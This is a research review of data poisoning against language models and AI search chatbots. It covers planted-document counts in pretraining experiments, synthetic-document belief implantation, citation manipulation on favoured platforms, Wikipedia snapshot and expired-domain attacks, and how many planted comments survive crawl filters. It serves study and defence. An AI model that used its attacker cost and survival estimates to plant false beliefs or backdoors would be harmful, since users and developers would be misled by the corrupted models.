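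Such a check depends on how well the graph covers the subject. The main graph contained 416,302 medical relationships. An alternative graph that Alber and colleagues tried captured only about 11% of true, harmless relationships. For a topic in a data void, a knowledge graph would probably contain neither the planted claim nor the true one, so the check couldn't distinguish them.

### Preferences between well-known brands

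Graf and colleagues, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, varied the amount of planted text more systematically. They tried to make models prefer Citroën to Renault, Boeing to Airbus and Pfizer to Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first brand for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They repeated 40 of the questions and answers throughout the training text and kept 20 for testing. A model's score is how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the first brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. Before post-training, models trained without the planted text scored between 52% and 55%.

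They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the corpus, and then post-trained each model on clean chat and safety examples. The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, before and after post-training. The second column gives the number of planted tokens at the 0.001% share, calculated from the 40-to-1 ratio. That number is 10 times as large at 0.01% and 100 times as large at 0.1%.

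| Parameters | Planted tokens at 0.001% | Increase at 0.001% | Increase at 0.01% | Increase at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 | 3.0, then 1.8 | 9.5, then 5.5 | 18.6, then 7.4 |
| 150 million | 60,000 | 4.7, then 3.1 | 16.0, then 5.3 | 20.1, then 5.6 |
| 260 million | 104,000 | 6.5, then 4.2 | 15.1, then 2.9 | 19.6, then 4.9 |
| 709 million | 284,000 | 11.1, then 1.5 | 17.6, then 2.7 | 20.7, then 0.9 |
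| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 11.2, then 2.3 | 18.7, then 3.3 | 19.0, then 2.6 |

At a corpus share of 0.001%, the increase before post-training grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The largest model also trained on 20 times as much text, and therefore on 20 times as much planted text (roughly 10,000 comments instead of 500, at about 50 tokens each), so the larger increase doesn't show that larger models are easier to influence.

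For these models, the amount of planted text predicts the effect better than its share of the corpus does. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on 260,000 to 284,000 planted tokens, and their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points. At ten times those amounts, the increases were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The pattern has exceptions, since 520,000 tokens raised the largest model's score by 11.2 points while 600,000 raised the 150-million-parameter model's by 16.0.

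Topic share doesn't explain these results well either. All the models trained on the same kind of web text, so the amount of genuine text about Boeing and Airbus should have grown in proportion to the corpus. At a corpus share of 0.001%, the topic share would be about the same for every model, yet the effect nearly quadrupled. In the pairs of models that saw similar amounts of planted text, the larger model saw about ten times as much genuine text about the brands, but the planted text had about the same effect on both models.

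This isn't strong evidence against topic share, because model size and corpus size grew together. If larger models learn rare material more easily, as Huang and colleagues found, that could have offset the extra competition. There may also have been little competition in the first place. Many pages mention Boeing and Airbus, but far fewer contain arguments that one is better for cargo airlines, and clean models had only a weak preference between the brands. In the formula, *g* was large but *c* may have been small or evenly balanced.

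The increase levelled off at around 20 points, even when the largest model saw 52 million planted tokens. Genuine text may have limited the attack, but the planted text also had very little variety. At 52 million tokens, each of the 40 passages would have appeared about 26,000 times, and repeating the same reasons more often may not help a model apply the preference to new ones.

The success of a poisoning attack doesn't always depend on the absolute number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack that worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with twice as many of each, and attributes its success to the percentage of poisoned examples.

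### What remains after post-training

After post-training, Graf and colleagues' largest model kept an increase of only 2.3 to 3.3 points. Planting a hundred times as much text made almost no difference. Each brand pair had only 20 test questions, so changes this small could be mostly noise.

The results in the table come from planted passages laid out as conversations between a user and an assistant. Planted text that looked like ordinary writing did no better. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels, the largest model's score still rose by 18.2 points before post-training, but afterwards it was 0.3 points below the clean model's. The smallest model kept an increase of 9.0 points. An attacker who spreads a preference through ordinary web comments might therefore have little effect on a large, post-trained model, at least for well-known brands.

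Zhang and colleagues got a more lasting effect with a similar attack. They used 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, and for the facts they planted wrong answers, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. They planted an average of at least a million tokens per comparison. The bias survived post-training for both products and facts. One reply to a user from a 7-billion-parameter model described Texas as slightly smaller than California and included invented areas for both states.

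There is plenty of genuine text about Texas and Mount Everest, so a famous subject is not automatically safe. But as with the brands, few documents may compare the two places directly, so a model would often have to work out the right answer from separate figures. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack at only one share of the corpus. That share is far larger than an attacker on a single niche subject would need if the attack depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share.

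It is unclear why Zhang and colleagues' effect lasted when most of Graf and colleagues' disappeared. Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on up to 52 million planted tokens about a single pair of brands. Zhang and colleagues imitated the chat formats of five existing models and used different post-training data, and either might have helped the effect last. Neither study tested an obscure subject.

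### Consistent falsehoods and scattered errors

There is no exact count of the competing statements about brand preferences in web text. Krestnikov avoided this problem by writing the whole training corpus. In the main experiment, models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters trained on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that reproduced these frequencies would give each solution half of the probability.

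Some of the wrong solutions contained a random error, such as a sum that was off by a few units. The others applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type, for instance that *a*(*b* + *c*) equals *ab* + *c*.

A model with no preference for truth can still give the correct answer a higher probability than any single wrong one. This can happen when errors are likely but hard to predict, because the model spreads its probability over many wrong answers. The 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution over the one error in its training data 87.4% of the time. When Krestnikov added up the probability of all the possible errors, the correct solution had 59.0% of the probability.

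That is still above half, so the largest model favoured truth over random errors. Smaller models showed no such preference on this corpus, although they put some probability on answers absent from their training data, which lowers their scores. On a second corpus, models with 12 million parameters or more showed the preference.

The preference disappeared against a consistent false rule. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 48.8% of the probability, and 49.3% when both solutions were equally long. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results, with 49% to 51% against a false rule and 55% to 57% against random errors. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. In that case, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6% of the probability, which Krestnikov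 cannot explain.

Krestnikov also trained models on two or four random errors for every correct solution.

| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Correct share if the model copies frequencies | Correct share measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 20% | 36% |

These results are for models with 86 million parameters and use a slightly different set of problems from the 59.0% figure. The correct solution prevailed less often as the number of errors grew, but still more often than its share of the training text would predict. An attacker whose documents contradicted each other would therefore do worse than *p* / (*p* + *c*) predicts, at least in this setting.

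For the consistent rule, Krestnikov varied the share of false solutions from 50% to 80%, using only the smallest model. This is the nearest thing to a test of topic share. The model assigned the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 53% of problems when half the solutions were false, 72% when 60% were, 85% at 70% and 90% at 80%. These figures rise faster than the false share because they count how often the false solution was likelier, not how much probability it received.

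Because these problems made up the entire corpus, the share of false text also determined the outcome without a learning threshold complicating it. The false text's share of the corpus equaled its share of the topic, which never happens on the web.

The advantage of truth over random errors may not extend to isolated facts either. Correct mathematics follows rules that a model can learn from other problems, which probably makes correct answers easier to predict than random errors. No rule would help a model predict who ran the general store in Harrold-Oklaunion in 1950. Random errors would still be spread across many answers, but the true answer might not get the extra probability it had in mathematics.

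Krestnikov's test on Wikipedia is somewhat closer to facts on the web. Half of the training paragraphs had every name replaced according to one fixed list, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models with up to 86 million parameters showed no preference for the true version, favoring it in 46% to 49% of paragraphs. An attacker couldn't achieve this consistency on the web, where many other documents would still place Paris in France.

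Cross-checks of that sort may help models favor true claims over false ones. When Krestnikov added steps linking the false-rule problems' answers to other areas of mathematics, the smallest model preferred the correct version 71% of the time, up from 47%. This result comes from the cruder one-to-one comparison, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The result still fits the idea that claims connected to a lot of other knowledge are harder to plant than isolated details.

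### Famous and obscure subjects compared

The most direct comparison of famous and obscure subjects comes from fine-tuning. In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) paired ten well-known subjects with ten obscure ones from the same fields, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They changed one detail in genuine articles about each subject, making the same change in every copy. For example, they changed Nvidia's founding year from 1993 to 1990. They turned the altered articles into questions and answers and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them.

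With 200 poisoned examples in each case, the error rate on the changed details rose by 34.9 percentage points for well-known subjects and 53.6 for obscure ones. The gap persisted when Peng and colleagues diluted the poison with 49 or 99 times as much clean, unrelated text. The most likely reason for the gap is that the model had learned more about the well-known subjects during pretraining, so the poison had more to overwrite.

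The attack was again more effective when the changes were consistent. In a mixture that was 99 parts clean text, changing a single detail increased errors more than scattering random changes through the articles. The increase was about a third larger for well-known subjects and about two-thirds larger for obscure ones.

Smaller models were more vulnerable. Their error rates rose 37% more than those of larger models on well-known subjects and 64% more on obscure ones. Capacity theory predicts that larger models learn rare claims more easily, but they may also have learned the genuine fact more firmly before the attack. Fine-tuning experiments can't show which of these effects would be stronger when a model learns both versions during pretraining.

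The main reason for caution is that the model learned the genuine facts first and the false ones last, with no later training to correct them. In pretraining, a developer shuffles the two together. Peng and colleagues also selected subjects by Google searches and Wikipedia page views, without counting training documents, so their results can't test the formula for topic share. Finally, they counted any wrong answer, whether or not it was the one the attacker planted.

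Something similar happens when a false document appears in the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models resist such a document more when it contradicts a well-known fact. This finding concerns text a model reads while answering, so it applies more to chatbots that search the web than to training.

### How many documents it takes to change a belief

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues studied how firmly a model holds a planted belief. They continued training Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents about one false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The invented documents included news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, all written as though the claim were true.

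The 24 facts differed in how much existing knowledge contradicted them. Some described events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others gave false accounts of earlier events or made plausible technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most extreme ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science.

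Most of the less extreme beliefs were durable. The models used them in related tasks and usually defended them in an argument with another model, even when the researchers told them their recent training had included something false. Beliefs that contradicted basic science were weaker. The model trained on the false law of gravity applied it to physics problems, but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text containing it.

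Belief in a false fact usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, and implausible facts needed more. That is 8 to 40 times the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish attack. The comparison is loose because Slocum and colleagues adjusted a finished model and tested for a detailed belief that the model could reason with. An attacker who only wants a model to repeat a false birthplace may need far fewer documents.

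*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) also varied the number of documents per fact. Sutradhar and Roger continued training Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts, stating the relevant fact before each document. They then put 80 false facts that were not in the training documents in the prompt, and measured how often the model treated them as its own knowledge without mentioning the prompt. The rate was 0.08 for the original model, 0.21 after training with either 1 or 10 documents per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500.

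The model had never trained on the 80 test facts, so those numbers measure how well it learned to accept whatever fact its prompt contained, not how many documents it would take to plant a particular fact. (The paper's text gives 0.08 as the result for one document per fact, but its table assigns that figure to the original model.) To get a model to believe one specific fact without a prompt, Sutradhar and Roger trained it on 10,000 documents, the top of the range that Slocum and colleagues found.

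### The missing pretraining test

No published pretraining experiment appears to vary topic share while holding the amount of planted text fixed, or to run the same attack on famous and obscure subjects. Such a test would not need a very large model. Researchers could invent several groups of people, as Gu and colleagues did, and for each person plant 1,000 documents giving a false birthplace. They would vary the number of documents giving the true birthplace from group to group, and adjust the amount of unrelated text to keep the corpus the same size.

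| Documents with the true birthplace | Documents with the false one | Probability of the false one under *p* / (*p* + *c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |

If only the corpus share or the poison count mattered, the attack would work equally well in all four groups. For a second set of people, researchers could keep the false documents at 80% of the total while raising their number from 8 to 80 and then 800. This would show where the learning threshold lies when the genuine account is also present. Researchers could then post-train the model to test whether this weakens false claims about obscure people as much as it weakened preferences between famous brands.

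Real documents would complicate the result, because planted and genuine text can differ in style as well as number. Krestnikov cites a 2024 study, *Formality Is Favored*, in which models that had learned conflicting claims tended to follow the more formal and better-written text. A polished fake article might therefore influence a model more than a genuine forum post, and an attacker might need fewer documents than the table implies.

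## What deployed systems show

More evidence comes from public chatbots than from controlled pretraining experiments, but most of it concerns chatbots that search the web before answering, because these are much quicker to test.

### One page in each void

Guerra and colleagues ran an unusually systematic test of the search route. They invented 56 harmless claims, split about equally among the five types of data void, and published one web page for each. One page reported that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Another described "algorithmic sanctuary zones", places without sensors or tracking. Before publishing, the researchers checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about the claims. They also gave every page distinctive details, such as a fictional Prof. Benji Nato, so they could recognise its content in an answer.

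Twenty-five days after the launch, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. Of the 504 responses, 156 (31%) used the planted content or linked to it, and 144 did both.

Success depended mostly on which website hosted the page. The researchers put 20 pages on a site more than six years old, 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google for indexing, and 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to discover.

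| System | Established site | New site, submitted | New site, not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |

Excluding the unsubmitted pages, the overall success rate was 42.3%. Those pages also serve as a rough control. Although they made different claims, they were written in the same way as the others and were publicly accessible, yet nothing from them appeared in 135 responses. The study does not cover training, and training can't explain the successes, since the researchers used ChatGPT-5.2 to write the pages and then questioned the same model about them.

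Of the 149 responses that used or cited a planted page, only 26.8% contained a warning, such as a remark that the claim was unverified. Warnings were more common when the question was sceptical, at 54% for ChatGPT and 29% for Gemini. The question's tone had no clear effect on whether the planted content appeared.

Claims attached to a recent event were most likely to succeed, and loaded questions about conspiracies were least likely. Invented terms did not do reliably better than average, even though they had no competing text. Adding statistics, citations and other features that are supposed to attract chatbots made no detectable difference.

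The 31% figure applies only to people who already use the attacker's wording. Guerra and colleagues assumed that someone had persuaded the user to look into the claim, so every question contained the planted term or idea. They also had no proper comparison with well-covered subjects. The closest test used a nonsensical claim linking the heavily reported Epstein files to an acrylic-nails company, which appeared in one of nine responses.

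### What separates success from failure

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied why some planted topics spread further than others. They first asked ten AI search systems, six of them Chinese, 120 ordinary questions each to see which sites the systems cited. Twenty sites supplied 71% of the citations in Baidu's Wenxin, but about 21% in DeepSeek. Many of the frequently cited sites publish posts from ordinary users. Of 22 such platforms the researchers tried, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting.

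They then wrote about an invented concept, an invented product and one side of an existing technology debate, and posted an article on each to nine of the favoured platforms. The last two columns of the table count only answers given on or after the day a system first cited a planted article.

| Topic | Systems citing it within a week | Answers citing it | Answers repeating planted details |
|---|---|---|---|
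| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Existing debate | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

Over the whole week, 17.5% of answers across all three topics cited a planted article. The debate already had plenty of other text, which may explain its weak result, but nobody had written about the product before. The questions about the product were requests for comparisons and buying advice, so real products may have competed with it even though its name was new. Liu and colleagues can't isolate the cause, because the subject, the amount of competition and the kind of question all changed together.

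In a follow-up, the researchers wrote about ten more invented topics, including foods, places and entertainment, and posted each on only three platforms. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one system's answers within a week, and eight were cited by more systems than the product had been. The product had three times as many pages as each of these topics, so a shortage of pages does not explain why fewer systems cited it.

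The choice of site had a large effect here too. For five little-known travel topics, Liu and colleagues posted one article on a favoured platform and a conflicting one on a site that the systems rarely or never cited. The favoured platform's article appeared first every time. On the best of the other sites, it took 20 posts before any system cited one, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site produced no citation within a week. By contrast, a model that trained on those 40 posts and the one rival article, and repeated each version as often as it appeared in the data, would give the WordPress version about 98% of the time.

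However, a claim on a personal site can make its way into AI answers. lilyraynyc's *The AI Slop Loop* describes how a BBC journalist used a personal site with little traffic to declare himself the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs. Google's AI answers and ChatGPT repeated the claim within 24 hours.

Publishing more articles on a favoured platform increases citations, but with diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues posted between 1 and 20 articles about each of six invented topics on Sohu, a Chinese media site. The topic with one article received 24 citations and the topic with 20 received 128. Each topic had a different number of articles, so differences between the topics may account for some of the increase.

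In another test, they paid a marketing firm $14 to promote "PedoSAT", a fictitious imaging technique. The firm published 13 posts within 28 minutes. An hour later, ByteDance's Doubao was citing one of them and repeating its invented details. No developer could have collected the posts and trained a new model in that time.

A chatbot can also keep repeating a claim after its source is deleted, even if its model was never trained on that claim. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles on the three main topics after eleven days, and Doubao was still citing the deleted pages about the invented concept when the test ended four days later. They suggest that it relied on cached copies or an index that had not yet updated. If a chatbot still repeats a claim after the page is removed, that therefore doesn't show that the model has learned it.

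### Chatbots and the Pravda network

The Pravda network, a large group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin stories, is a suspected real-world attempt to influence chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. The audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, repeating each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

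The two studies measured somewhat different things. The audit's researchers complain that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, chose obscure ones to get around safety filters, and grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. But the audit also found that these warnings can be weak. Of the 30 responses that linked to Pravda without supporting the false claim, about a third presented its stories as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

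The links appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, including some about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Mainstream outlets had not covered these details. The researchers concluded that a shortage of reliable coverage explained the links better than deliberate flooding, because successful flooding should have produced links in answers to broad questions too.

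That conclusion is too strong, because flooding should also work best on narrow questions, where there is little other text to outnumber. The comparison is weak anyway, since the audit included only three broad questions.

Scarce coverage also explains the links better than it explains the false answers. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Gemini may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training, made them up or accepted the question's premise. The researchers think the claims are unlikely to have been made up, partly because several chatbots supported the same ones. But models trained on the same web pages could also support the same claims, and the audit did not test the chatbots with search switched off.

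DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) appears to be the closest thing to a published reply. It reports that Common Crawl contained about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Such text clearly reaches crawls, but the audit was probably too early to detect any effect on training.

### Traces in trained models

When a planted claim reaches a chatbot's answer through search, the attacker's page has dominated the text the chatbot retrieved. The model need not have changed, and it might not make the claim if search were off or if it retrieved a better page. A citation doesn't rule out training as the source, because the chatbot may have learned the claim earlier and then found a page that supports it.

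To identify the route, investigators have to remove search from the test. They can question a model with search disabled, as *What Drives AI Citations* (2026) did to find out what the models behind AI search engines had already learned. They can also use a model that never had search, or compare models trained before and after a phrase began to spread.

One example is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. Gizmodo, drawing on reporting by Retraction Watch, traces it to a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls, where software may have read straight across two columns and joined unrelated words. Faulty translations from Farsi later introduced the phrase into two more papers, and ZME Science reports that it appears in at least 22 papers in total.

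Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced "vegetative electron microscopy" to training data by comparing models. Witzenberger explains in Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* that GPT-3 produces the phrase but older models do not. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 without web search, so the model could not have looked the phrase up. It is also unlikely to have combined the words by chance, because the exact phrase already existed in print. The team considers Common Crawl the most likely source. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o have since produced the phrase too.

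This is good evidence that a model can absorb a rare error from web text without anyone planning it. Nobody knows how many copies that took. The number can't be inferred from the 22 papers, since many may have appeared after GPT-3's training and some authors may have got the phrase from a chatbot. Very little text contradicted the error. Many documents discuss scanning electron microscopy, a real technique, but until recently nobody had a reason to write that vegetative electron microscopy does not exist.

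The evidence from the "bixonimania" case is much weaker. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented this eyelid condition, supposedly caused by screen use, to show students how information gets into language models. She mentioned it in a few blog posts and wrote preprints (research papers posted without peer review) under the name of a fictional researcher at a nonexistent university. She wrote in one that it was entirely made up, and in the acknowledgements she thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. According to Smithsonian Magazine, ChatGPT could nevertheless suggest the disease to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids.

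In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls noticing "immediately" that chatbots had picked up the blogs and preprints. She believes the text reached the models through Common Crawl, but crawling, filtering and training usually take months, so such a quick appearance suggests that the chatbots found it through search. She acknowledges that chatbots also take in real-time information from the internet, and she describes no test with search switched off. Later models may have learned the name in training, especially after a peer-reviewed article cited one of the preprints, but her account doesn't show whether they did.

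The small number of documents also suggests, though less clearly, that the material reached the models through search rather than training. In the 2025 pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to make models produce gibberish, and Osmanovic Thunström published far fewer. But "vegetative electron microscopy" may have entered GPT-3 from a handful of papers, so a small number doesn't rule out training.

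Real medical text offered some protection. When Osmanovic Thunström described her symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out. Many pages explain sore eyes, but at first only invented text would have matched a question that named bixonimania. Either search or training could produce this difference.

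### Tracking a void by search rank

For the search route, defenders can track how a data void fills over time. In *Data Void Exploits*, Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2025) reconstructed past Google results by repeating a search with successively later cut-off dates. They had a language model label each of the top 50 pages as disinformation, counter-content or irrelevant, then scored each side by adding up 1/rank for its pages. For example, disinformation in first, second and fourth place would score 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75, and counter-content in third and fifth place would score about 0.53.

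They tested this on the name Nellie Ohr, which emerged in mid-2017 in a conspiracy theory about the investigation into Donald Trump's links with Russia. At first, pages promoting the theory filled the search results. Counter-content then rose, and the two alternated in the lead for about two years before the rankings settled. Counter-content scored highest when mainstream outlets such as the *New York Times* were debunking the theory, which was also when public interest in the name peaked.

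Mannino and colleagues also simulated the contest as a game in which each side adds one page per turn. They used Wikipedia articles on opposing subjects, such as optimism and pessimism, as stand-ins for the two sides' pages. A defender who published the most relevant and influential pages first did better 95% of the time than one who chose pages at random, and the choice mattered most early on. A variant of this strategy that also considered cost was cheaper in the first turns. A defender who did better than random could still rank below the disinformation, and searching Wikipedia is much simpler than searching the web.

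The score doesn't apply directly to training data, because training documents have no rank. It counts the first search result 50 times as much as the fiftieth, while a model may learn as much from an obscure page as from a prominent one. Topic share is the natural replacement. A defender could search each new Common Crawl archive for a name, have a language model label the pages in the same way, and track each side's share over time. The labels would also separate pages that support a claim from pages that contradict it, which Kandpal and colleagues' counts do not.

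The advice on counter-content would need more revision. One influential article can take the top search result, but in a training corpus it may be only one document, unless other sites copy it and the copies survive deduplication. If an attacker has published 800 documents about a person and there are 200 genuine ones, defenders would need to add 600 more for genuine documents to make up half the total.

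Counter-content also has different deadlines in search and in training. In search, it helps most while people are still looking up the name. For training, it has to be online when a crawler collects pages for the next corpus, which may be long after public interest has faded. A model that has already finished training will not learn from it, although a chatbot that searches the web could still find it.

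Both versions of the method require a defender who already knows which words to watch, as Mannino and colleagues assume. That assumption is reasonable for a name that conspiracy theorists are promoting, but much less so for a village or a private individual nobody is searching for.

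## From posted page to training document: survival rates and cost estimates

In the pretraining experiments, researchers put poisoned documents straight into the training data. An attacker on the open web has to publish documents and hope that a crawler saves them and the developer's filters keep them. The number to publish is therefore the number needed in the training data divided by the survival rate, which is the fraction of published documents that get through both steps. At a survival rate of 4%, for instance, getting 250 poisoned documents into the training data requires publishing 6,250.

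### Expired domains and Wikipedia edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much of a dataset an outsider could control in two situations. One involves large collections of captioned images, such as LAION-400M, that store only the images' web addresses and leave each user to download the pictures. Some of those addresses were on domains whose registration had lapsed, so a new owner could serve different pictures. The researchers ranked the expired domains by images per dollar and found that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost about $60 a year. They bought a few domains from each of ten datasets, served no altered images, and logged more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

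That price doesn't apply to web text. Common Crawl stores its own copy of each page, so someone who buys a domain later cannot change the stored copy. The 0.01% also comes from whichever domains happen to be for sale, and these may include nothing about a particular village or person.

The other estimate concerned Wikipedia. Developers usually train on the regular snapshots that Wikipedia publishes, and a snapshot preserves a false edit if it copies the article before an editor reverses the change. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit records to see how long editors took to reverse bad changes, and estimated how well an outsider could predict when a snapshot would reach each article. From these two results, and without making any edits themselves, they concluded that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. In 35 other languages the figure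 ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

The researchers made cautious assumptions, such as a single attempt per article, but they doubt anyone would reach these rates in practice. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts.

Zhang and colleagues used the 6.5% to argue that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, the share in their main experiments. They put Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data behind the original OLMo model and multiplied the two figures to get 0.27% of the corpus. But the 4.3% is probably a misreading of 4.3 billion tokens. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the corpus, lists that many from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks, out of 3,059 billion. That is 0.14%, which lowers the product to about 0.009%, less than a tenth of the 0.1% Zhang and colleagues wanted to justify.

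Developers sometimes repeat Wikipedia during training, but they would have to repeat it about 30 times to reach 4.3%. Even 0.009% is an overestimate, because it counts every word of an edited article as the attacker's.

Wikipedia's share of training text has fallen as corpora have grown. According to Carlini and colleagues, it supplied over 75% of the words for BERT, a 2018 model, and 1.5% of The Pile. The same 6.5% of articles would have made up about 5% of BERT's data and 0.1% of The Pile. These figures are little help in assessing a data void, because a village with one Wikipedia article still has one article however large the corpus gets. For an attacker interested in that village, 6.5% is more useful as a survival rate, meaning the average chance that a single edit reaches the snapshot.

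### What happens to a planted comment

Wikipedia is a small and unusually well-moderated part of the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimated how often public comments on ordinary web pages survive into training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in their copies of the pages, and ran those copies through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3.

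| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from one million |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them, and the whole chain lets through about 0.13%.

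The 0.13% survival rate is calculated over every web page tried, including the 96.6% that have no comments. If an attacker skipped those pages, only the later stages would remove comments, and about 4% of the comments placed would survive. By this estimate, getting 250 documents to survive requires trying about 192,000 pages but placing only about 6,300 comments.

The filters keep or discard whole pages, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, only a little more often than pages with planted ones. Survival did not rise significantly when Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds. About 12% of the pages passed the rule-based and English filters, which is close to the rate for web text in general. Olmo 3's developers kept 15% of documents at a similar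 stage, and Soldaini and colleagues, who used a different set of early filters for Dolma, kept about 16% of the raw text.

The estimate is probably too high for a real attack. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, so they did not measure how many comments moderators or spam filters would remove. Only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the figure of 192,000 pages would rise to more than 800,000. All the pages were already in the archive, whereas a new comment has to stay online until a crawler returns. On the other hand, many pages failed because they were not in English, so the rate for English pages would be higher. The results come from one developer's filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

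Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. That comparison assumes an attacker plants a comment on every page that carries comments. It also compares a share of crawled pages with a share of the documents left after filtering, and counts a page with a 38-word planted comment as though the attacker had written the whole page.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

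Graf and colleagues also examined advertisements as a way to get text onto other people's pages. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% of the slots were empty, because browsers load advertisements after the page itself and Common Crawl saves the page first. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, some slots contained text, but none of it came from advertisers.

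Text that survives every filter may still not reach the model in its original form, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages that had passed the filters, more than 250 for each kind of attack, one paragraph at a time.

| Planted text | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
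| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the preceding text | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting would be a strong defence against the gibberish backdoor. If only 1.2% of the poisoned documents kept their effect, an attacker would need about 21,000 to survive filtering to end up with 250 that work, which would require posting more than 500,000 comments. This assumes that the developer discards the original pages instead of training on both versions.

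Rewriting offers much less protection against a false claim about an obscure subject. A sentence that gives the wrong birthplace for a person is already ordinary prose, and a good paraphrase preserves the claim. True statements would presumably survive at a similar rate, so the attacker's share of the text on that topic would hardly change.

### Pages the attacker owns

An attacker can also publish whole pages, and the rates for comments don't apply to these. A site's owner doesn't need a comment form or a moderator's approval. But a new site has few links pointing to it, so a crawler may never find it. Its pages also have to pass the filters on their own text, whereas a comment is a small part of a page that somebody else wrote. If the site contains hundreds of similar pages, deduplication may remove most of them.

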